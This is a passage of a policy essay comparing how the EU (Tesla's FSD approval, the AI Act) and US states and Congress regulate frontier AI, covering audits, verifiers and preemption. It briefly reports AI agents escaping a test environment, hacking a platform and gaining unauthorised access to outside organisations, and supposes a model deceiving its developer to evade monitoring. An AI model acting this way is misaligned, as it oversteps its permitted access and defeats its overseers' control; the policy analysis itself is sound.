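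The gap between what RDW had to establish and what Tesla advertises is wider, because a system can be as safe as other driver-assistance systems without saving any lives. ETSC points to American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping technology already prevent.

### Software that changes after approval

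Tesla can change the behaviour of cars already on the road by sending them new software. In the United States it can do this without prior approval, according to Electrek (2026). In Europe, the authority that approved the system has to assess changes to it.

The first set of changes in November shows how this works. 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes the steps:

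1. Tesla asked RDW to approve the changes.
2. RDW assessed whether they would make the system or the car drive worse, or have unintended effects, and concluded that they would not.
3. RDW decided that the original approval still applied under the same conditions, so it did not amend the document.
4. It notified the nine other countries that were using the approval at the time.
5. Tesla could then send the update to cars with its latest hardware.

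The other countries did not have to repeat the review themselves. Owners in Finland also do not normally need a new inspection when they add the system to an existing car. Traficom says this is because the type-approval authority has already assessed the car with the system under international rules on software updates.

This saves a great deal of work, but countries that recognised the approval rely on RDW for later versions too. Flanders drove its 5,000 kilometres with a version that Tesla has since replaced. This hardly matters if an update only lowers a speed setting, but it matters much more if Tesla retrains the software, because retraining a system that learned to drive from examples may change its behaviour in situations that nobody thought to retest.

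Because the document was not amended, the original approval may still permit a speed margin of 50 per cent. If so, the 10 per cent limit may depend on Tesla's current software and on RDW's willingness to refuse a later increase. EU-wide approval could settle this by making the lower margin an explicit condition.

RDW also monitors how the system performs in use. Tesla must report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports. The rules require the performance reports at least once a year, but RDW has asked for them monthly for now. Monthly reports should reveal a sudden rise in collisions after an update, though not a small increase in rare fatal crashes.

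### Forum shopping or useful scrutiny?

Tesla chose RDW as its first approval authority and put public pressure on it. In November 2025, Tesla posted a call to action on X that mentioned RDW. RDW replied that Tesla was due to show in February 2026 that the system met the requirements. RDW approved the system two months after that, so it did not simply keep to Tesla's timetable. There is no evidence that Tesla chose RDW for its leniency, and a firm looking for an easy certificate would probably not have accepted 18 months of testing.

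RDW approved a speed margin of 50 per cent, which Germany and France would not accept. Under ordinary type approval, they would normally have had to admit the cars anyway. Under Article 39, they could withhold both recognition and their votes. Tesla lowered the margin everywhere, so this second layer of scrutiny made the product safer than RDW had required.

This success has limits, because the speed margin was a menu option that any driver could see. There is no public evidence that the other authorities found a hidden fault, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians in low sun. Such faults are harder to find by reading a file, and only a few countries did their own driving.

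A form of forum shopping is more plausible in the recognitions that followed. Tesla needed other countries to accept the Dutch approval, and small countries could do so quickly and with little work. Each recognition gave more drivers access to a system they would lose if the EU rejected it, making rejection politically harder. Some decisions also had little to do with testing. Before Italy had recognised the approval, its deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, declared the country's support after speaking with Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

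### Before the vote

The committee of member states did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission moved the next one from 1 to 15 December, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The committee had still not voted by 5 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote at the 15 December meeting only as possible. The Commission is drafting a decision, and Jakobi reports a letter in which the Commission says that everyone involved considers technical changes necessary before EU-wide approval. The Dutch authorities submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

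France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour of EU-wide authorisation. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that the French ministry asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France and prompt responses to feedback from French drivers. These requests resemble a small national supplement, but France may have little power to enforce them once the system is approved across the EU.

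Even if all 12 countries that have approved the system, plus Germany and France, vote in favour, Tesla still needs at least one more state and the required share of the population. National recognition does not guarantee a vote in favour. Finland, for example, has said that its decision does not commit it to supporting EU approval, according to BriefTea's *Tesla driver-assist system now legal in Finland*. Large countries matter most for the population requirement, since Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half of the EU's inhabitants.

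A vote in favour would also end the arrangement that gave individual countries their influence, because every member state would have to accept the system, including any that voted against it. Conditions that governments want to make binding, such as the lower speed margin or monthly reports, would have to be in the text they vote on.

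## The EU AI Act's single rulebook for general-purpose models

EU governments can withhold recognition of Tesla's Dutch approval until the committee votes, but they have no such choice about general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 88* of the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives the European Commission exclusive powers to supervise these models, which its AI Office exercises. No authority has to approve a model before its release.

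The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, those used for particular purposes where mistakes could do serious harm, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. National authorities supervise most of these systems. Some also need a certificate from a notified body, the kind of competing certifier that approved PIP's breast implants. If a Polish firm builds a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, the Commission supervises the model and a Polish authority supervises the tool.

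### Duties for the most capable models

The strictest duties depend on how much computation went into training a model. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning its abilities could cause large-scale harm.

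A common estimate of the computation is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of words in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, and its provider has extra duties. A provider can work this out before training starts, but the figure measures effort, not danger, and better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

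The provider of a model with systemic risk has to do the following:

1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.
2. It evaluates the model with standardised, up-to-date methods. These include adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
3. It assesses and reduces systemic risks from the model's development, release and use, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control.
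4. It reports serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay.
5. It protects the model and the computers that hold it against attackers.

The last four duties come from Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. The article does not specify how many tests are enough or how low a risk has to be.

### What signing the Code of Practice means

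A voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Under the safety chapter, a company writes down in advance how it will judge systemic risks and gives the AI Office a report on each model. It must also base its decisions to develop or release a model on whether the risks are acceptable, according to text quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025). For incidents that must be reported "without undue delay", the chapter sets deadlines for the first report: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

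The Code also requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the company's own staff. A company can go without external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. It must explain its choice of evaluator to the AI Office.

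That explanation is only a modest safeguard, because the company still chooses the evaluator and nobody accredits evaluators for this work. An evaluator who wants to be hired again has the same reason to be lenient that pollution auditors in Gujarat had. But the regulator sees the report and does not have to accept its conclusion, as with medical device audits under MDSAP.

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign.

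A company that signs the Code only makes a promise about its own conduct, and the AI Office does not certify its models. Article 55 also gives the Code less legal weight than a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard is presumed to meet the duties it covers. Until one exists, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

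Signing the EU code of practice brings some of the benefits of a certificate. The European Commission promises signatories increased trust in its *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A company can thus gain trust before anyone has checked its tests. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. In their open letter, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

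### What member states can still add

The Act leaves member states almost no room to add their own rules for general-purpose models. France, for example, could not require its own test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks before the model goes on sale there. Under Article 88, a national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to use its powers, but cannot use them itself.

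For AI systems, the Act's first recital rules out national restrictions on development, marketing and use unless the Act explicitly authorises them. The main exceptions are narrow:

- Article 2(11) allows laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.
- Articles 5(5) and 26(10) allow stricter laws on remote biometric identification, such as police use of facial recognition.
- Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states.
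- Articles 79 and 82 let national authorities act against a system that presents a risk, in some cases even if it complies with the Act.

As a further exception, Article 114(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a country introduce a stricter rule on the basis of new scientific evidence. The rule must protect the environment or the working environment from a problem specific to that country, and the Commission must approve it. A dangerous model available across the EU would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

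Italy's AI law of September 2025 shows what a government can do within these limits. The law states that it creates no obligations beyond the Act's for AI systems and general-purpose models. It mostly regulates the people who use AI, and it doesn't require developers such as OpenAI or Google to run more safety tests. Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell their clients about it. Judges must make their own decisions, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. The law also made spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. It steers public buyers towards suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy, a mild version of France's conditions for cloud services.

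Italy has had more effect on AI companies through other EU laws. Its data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and acted against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. The AI Act leaves EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety in place. These laws add a second layer of scrutiny, but for a different purpose. A privacy regulator may find that a company collected personal data unlawfully, but it has no reason to test whether the company's model can help someone make a biological weapon.

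### Where providers can choose a certifier

Makers of high-risk systems can choose their certifier, but most do not need one:

- For uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems.
- Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.43* explains.
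- AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment already required for the product, which often involves a notified body.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 125*, the Act relies so much on self-assessment because existing certifiers have little experience with these risks. This is a fair reason to start slowly, since an inexperienced certifier could give false confidence. But self-assessment depends on the provider's competence and honesty, and a recruitment tool that rejects qualified people can do a lot of damage before a national authority notices.

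Where a biometric system needs a notified body, the European Commission's copy of Article 43 states that "the provider may choose any of the notified bodies". A company in Spain can go to one in Slovakia. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority does the assessment and the provider has no choice, which prevents forum shopping for some of the most sensitive uses.

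According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and returns for later checks. It can see the training data where relevant, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. A provider may not apply to two bodies at once, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals. However, the Act does not require providers to disclose applications they withdrew, as the medical device rules require of manufacturers. A provider that expects a refusal could therefore withdraw and apply to another body, as carmakers could before the diesel scandal.

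A provider may also avoid the certifier by how it describes its product. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bases this classification on the purpose the provider gives the system. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify. This spares harmless features an expensive assessment, but it gives the provider a reason to describe a borderline feature as a convenience.

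The same amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Union blames delays in writing standards and in setting up national systems for assessment. If the standards are still missing when the rules take effect, every provider of a biometric system that falls under these rules will need a notified body, and few may be available. Medical device makers faced long queues after their rules changed because there were too few notified bodies. But the amendments could also reduce duplication, because the Commission can limit overlapping AI requirements where a product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does.

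### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. In September, a spokesperson said that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

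The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

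Two incidents in the summer made these questions urgent. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A Claude model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

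In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had therefore not yet reached the stage where it could fine them.

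It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on accidents during internal tests. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The two provisions may be compatible if providers must account for development risks once they release a model. On that reading, the Commission could penalise a poor risk assessment after a release, but it would have little power over a model that a company only uses internally. Member states could not close this gap with a stricter version of Article 55.

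### One regulator instead of 27

A single regulator removes one form of forum shopping, because a model provider cannot move to a country with a more lenient authority the way a carmaker or hip-implant maker can. A single regulator also concentrates scarce expertise. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the member states divided these people equally, each would have one or two, too few to test even one frontier model thoroughly.

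The drawback is that, under the Act, nobody else in the EU can correct the AI Office's mistakes. Germany could hold out for changes to Tesla's software. But if the AI Office accepts a weak argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks, a German authority that disagrees can only ask the Office to reconsider.

How much this reduces safety depends on what a second authority would have done. A national authority that only reread the provider's report to the AI Office would add as little as a second car authority running the same emissions test. An authority with its own tests and specialists, for example in attacks on power grids, might find dangers that the AI Office missed.

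The Act provides partial substitutes. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, and the European Commission convened the panel in October for a special meeting on loss of control. But the panel depends on the Commission to obtain information from companies. The AI Office's channel for whistleblowers may be more useful, because employees can reveal what a company left out of its own report. The audits of PIP's implants and of Microsoft's defence cloud failed because of omissions of this kind.

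Having a single regulator also concentrates political pressure on it. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. The Commission depends less on any one AI company than some governments depend on their carmakers, but it negotiates the EU's trade relations and wants European firms to adopt AI. If it enforced the rules leniently against a provider to avoid a trade dispute, stricter governments could not protect their own markets under the Act.

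The Commission could get some of the benefit of a second authority without letting 27 countries write their own rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedures the Commission has had since August 2026 for appointing independent experts to evaluate models. These experts could repeat a random sample of the tests that providers report, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, which would expose careless or dishonest testing. They could also check the AI Office's judgement, but only if someone other than the Commission chose them and they had the right to publish their disagreements with the Office.

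## State laws, federal bills and the White House Accord in the United States

The United States has three state laws on the safety of frontier models, competing federal proposals and a set of voluntary pledges, but no federal statute. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York rewrote its RAISE Act along similar lines in 2026, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The EU, by contrast, has one rulebook for frontier models and one regulator to enforce it. Congress now has to decide whether a national law should be a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that preempts their laws.

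Law firms disagree about how serious the fragmentation already is. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws and describes an emerging common state model. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market, about the share of new cars sold in states that follow California's emission standards. Few developers could afford to stay out of a market that large, so the strictest state rule may in practice apply everywhere.

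### Three laws from one template

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They impose the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do so, for example, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

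A large developer has four main duties in each state:

1. It publishes a safety framework that explains how it recognises dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to release a model. It must then follow this framework.
2. It publishes a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' part in them.
3. It sends the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.
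4. It reports critical safety incidents.

The differences are mostly in deadlines, penalties and audits:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
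| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Statement of ownership | None | Every two years | Every year |

Suppose a developer realises on 1 March that its model has deceived it to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer has until 4 March to tell New York and Illinois and until 16 March to tell California. It would probably send all three states the same facts by 4 March, so California's longer deadline would add no work.

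The two laws word their framework requirements slightly differently. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference could matter, because a company can satisfy California's law with very little detail. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory and general terms. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but a vague framework contains few specific commitments to violate.

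New York's regulator can also add rules, for instance on what a company must disclose after an incident, so developers cannot assume that the three laws will stay as similar as they are now.

Under the template all three states share, the theft of a model or the loss of control over one counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, unless it falls under another part of the definition. Without an injury, the OpenAI and Claude incidents of summer 2026 would not have been reportable as a loss of control. A second state with the same definition does not close this gap, just as a second European laboratory running the same emissions test would not have detected Volkswagen's cheating.

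### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audit requirement.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's requirements on frameworks and reports. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within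 30 days.

These safeguards leave auditors with much of the usual incentive to please the developers who hire them. The payment rule prevents a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Nobody licenses the auditors, and Bullock notes that the law gives the state no explicit power to write rules for them. He expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

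The audit also checks only whether a company has followed its own framework, so an auditor can report substantial compliance even if the framework is weak. The audit could still expose a company that skipped its own tests, which California's law can't do without an investigation or a whistleblower.

### Whose rules count as compliance

The three laws accept only federal rules as a substitute for their own, and to different extents. A company cannot comply by following another state's law or by signing the EU's Code of Practice.

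California's emergency office may designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and developers can then follow those instead (Morrison Foerster, 2025). New York has a similar clause, but developers who use it must send the state copies of their federal incident reports, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). They would still need to publish the framework and model reports that the state requires.

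Illinois goes further by letting a company meet all its obligations under the Act through a designated federal rule, to the extent that it complies with that rule. The rule must address catastrophic risk in an equivalent way, and its requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least equivalent to the state's. If Congress passed a law that met these conditions, developers could reuse most of their federal evidence in Illinois even without preemption.

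A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would also have accepted a commitment to the EU's safety and security requirements, or certain agreements with a federal agency, if the developer's safety protocol was similar enough. That clause would have allowed the kind of reuse between the EU and the United States that SB 315 does not allow.

### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties for frontier developers with limits on state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft closely followed the state template, but it gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and did not cover models deceiving their developers.

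The draft's main addition was a new type of certifier, the independent verification organisation. Large developers would have had to hire one within a year of enactment and obtain an audit every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the Commerce Department, would have licensed these verifiers. The draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and the power to write rules on verifiers' methods and conflicts of interest.

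In exchange, states could not have enforced any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Bullock argues that this restriction would have reached well beyond the three frontier laws. Development included training and testing a model before release, and courts often judge a state law by its effect. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots could become unenforceable if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material.

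He called the federal part the best framework anyone had proposed and still judged the draft harmful overall because of its preemption clause.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July as its latest step. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

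The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, also needs a licensed verifier. The procedure would be as follows:

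1. A prospective verifier submits a plan of its tests, methods and staff to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary may license it only if the plan is adequate and the applicant has shown its independence from the AI industry.
2. The developer chooses and hires a licensed verifier and gives it timely access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The verifier must report any material limit on its access.
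3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that response is good enough, and the Under Secretary receives its opinion too.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier reports this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

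The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

This design resembles the medical device audits under MDSAP more than Europe's system of notified bodies. The verifier gives the regulator detailed findings but does not issue a certificate that grants market access. The developer and the regulator receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot ask the verifier to soften it before the regulator sees it.

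The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which could serve the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill does not limit how often they may switch.

Whether verifiers should be free to choose their own methods is harder to judge. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, since such standards would soon be out of date. Fathom, a nonprofit, also supports the bill, but it developed the verifier model and has a stake in its success. But because methods can differ between verifiers, a developer worried about cybersecurity tests could pick the verifier with the easiest ones, unless the Under Secretary sets demanding minimum requirements.

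The bill would make verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. The PIP case suggests that liability is a slow deterrent anyway. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives verifiers a strong reason to put problems in writing.

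The standard for acceptable risk is less reassuring. A developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. For example, a model might bring $500 billion in benefits and have a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so a verifier that simply compared the two figures would accept that chance of disaster. The people harmed might not share in the benefits.

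### What the FRONTIER Act would preempt

The July bill would limit preemption to disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. On these subjects, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate companies and people who use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to preempt.

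This comes much closer than the June draft to replacing one set of rules with another. The bill also appears to preserve whistleblower protections in California and Illinois, because these concern disclosures by employees, not developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue for penalties, so states would keep a role in enforcement. But unlike the June draft, the bill sets no end date for preemption.

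The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. The preemption clause has no delayed start date, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier could begin even later, because its deadline runs from the date the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for clients. If the bill became law tomorrow, California would probably lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal ones applied. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

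### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and override state AI laws. In mid-September the senators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published the bill's text.

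In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

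Licensing of auditors is an important difference between these proposals. Without it, a federal audit would have the same weakness as the one in Illinois, because nobody would check the auditors before developers hired them. Preemption would then prevent states from adding that check.

### The White House Accord

While Congress negotiates, the White House has obtained voluntary promises. The Accord that companies signed in September 2026 contained four commitments and no dates. A meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, produced the dates in December. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists what each of the six companies has agreed to do:

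- By 31 December 2026, it forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, are not among the six.

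Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments do not assign any public body to license auditors or repeat their work. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for internal standards, so a company may hire an auditor before it has finished writing the rules to be checked. The board committee provides some oversight, but it is part of the company being audited. Desai's question about who audits the AI auditors therefore remains open, although his firm would profit from one possible answer, compulsory accreditation.

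The Accord may still lead to earlier audits. Illinois does not require an audit until 2028, and a federal verifier could not start until Congress acts and an Under Secretary issues licences. To avoid duplicate work, a company could ask its auditor now to cover what Illinois will require, including a list of staff, a description of methods and a public summary, though the published commitments do not require it to.

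### The case for a national ceiling

Supporters of preemption argue that separate state laws are costly, that they may conflict, and that states lack the expertise to regulate frontier models.

The cost argument is weak for the laws that exist today, because complying with all of them is a small burden for a company that spends billions on AI. The company can write one framework detailed enough for New York, report every incident within 72 hours and commission one audit for Illinois. It would also send the same quarterly summary to three offices, for a total of 12 submissions a year, and file two statements of ownership.

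The argument becomes much stronger if more states pass their own laws, because ten states with different audit criteria could require ten separate audits. Congress could prevent this and still allow stricter state rules by requiring every state to accept evidence from a common federal audit and to test only what its own law adds.

Direct conflicts are also hard to find, because none of the main duties in one law prevents a company from meeting those in the other two. A conflict would most likely arise if one state required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret, but all three laws allow redactions that state or federal law requires. Regulators could still disagree, for example about whether an update changes a model enough to need a new report. A company can usually satisfy them by following the stricter interpretation.

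Expertise is the best of the three arguments. Bullock explains that federal agencies have far more staff and experience with complex rules than a state emergency office, and that only the federal government can manage threats to national security. He also describes how, without a proper procedure, the administration used export controls in June 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to use the bill's emergency orders, with written reasons and a right to a hearing, whenever it restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

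But this supports having a capable federal regulator, which could work just as well above a floor. The connection with preemption is mainly political. Obernolte had long wanted to override state AI laws, and Trahan accepted that in return for federal oversight. If Congress will pass strong federal rules only with preemption, preemption may be worth accepting, provided it covers only the subjects the federal law regulates.

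### The case against

Opponents fear that a weak national rule would replace stronger state ones. The June draft would have done this for incident reports, because its 15-day deadline was five times as long as New York's. The July bill adopts the same 72-hour deadline as New York and Illinois. It also goes further than all three states by counting the theft of a model or loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

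The bill is weaker where the technology may change. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but cannot lower them. If better training methods make a dangerous model possible with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the bill will not cover that model. The European Commission, by contrast, can designate a model below its own threshold. States might be able to fill part of this gap, because the bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. But the bill bars state rules on incident reports for AI models in general, so a court might leave states little room.

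The July bill's history is the best evidence for letting states experiment. The bill's compliance audit provision repeats much of the Illinois clause almost word for word, including the ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result. Its ownership filing requirements, which were not in the June draft, closely follow those in New York and Illinois. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, Congress might not have had these state provisions to copy.

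The states have not yet shown which approach works best, though, because their three laws are nearly identical and no company has undergone an Illinois audit. California and Illinois also prefer a single rule within their own borders, since both bar their cities from regulating frontier developers. A federal floor would let Illinois carry out its first audits in 2028, and Congress could then compare their findings with the licensed verifiers' reports on the same companies.

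## Whether evaluators can rely on each other's tests of frontier models

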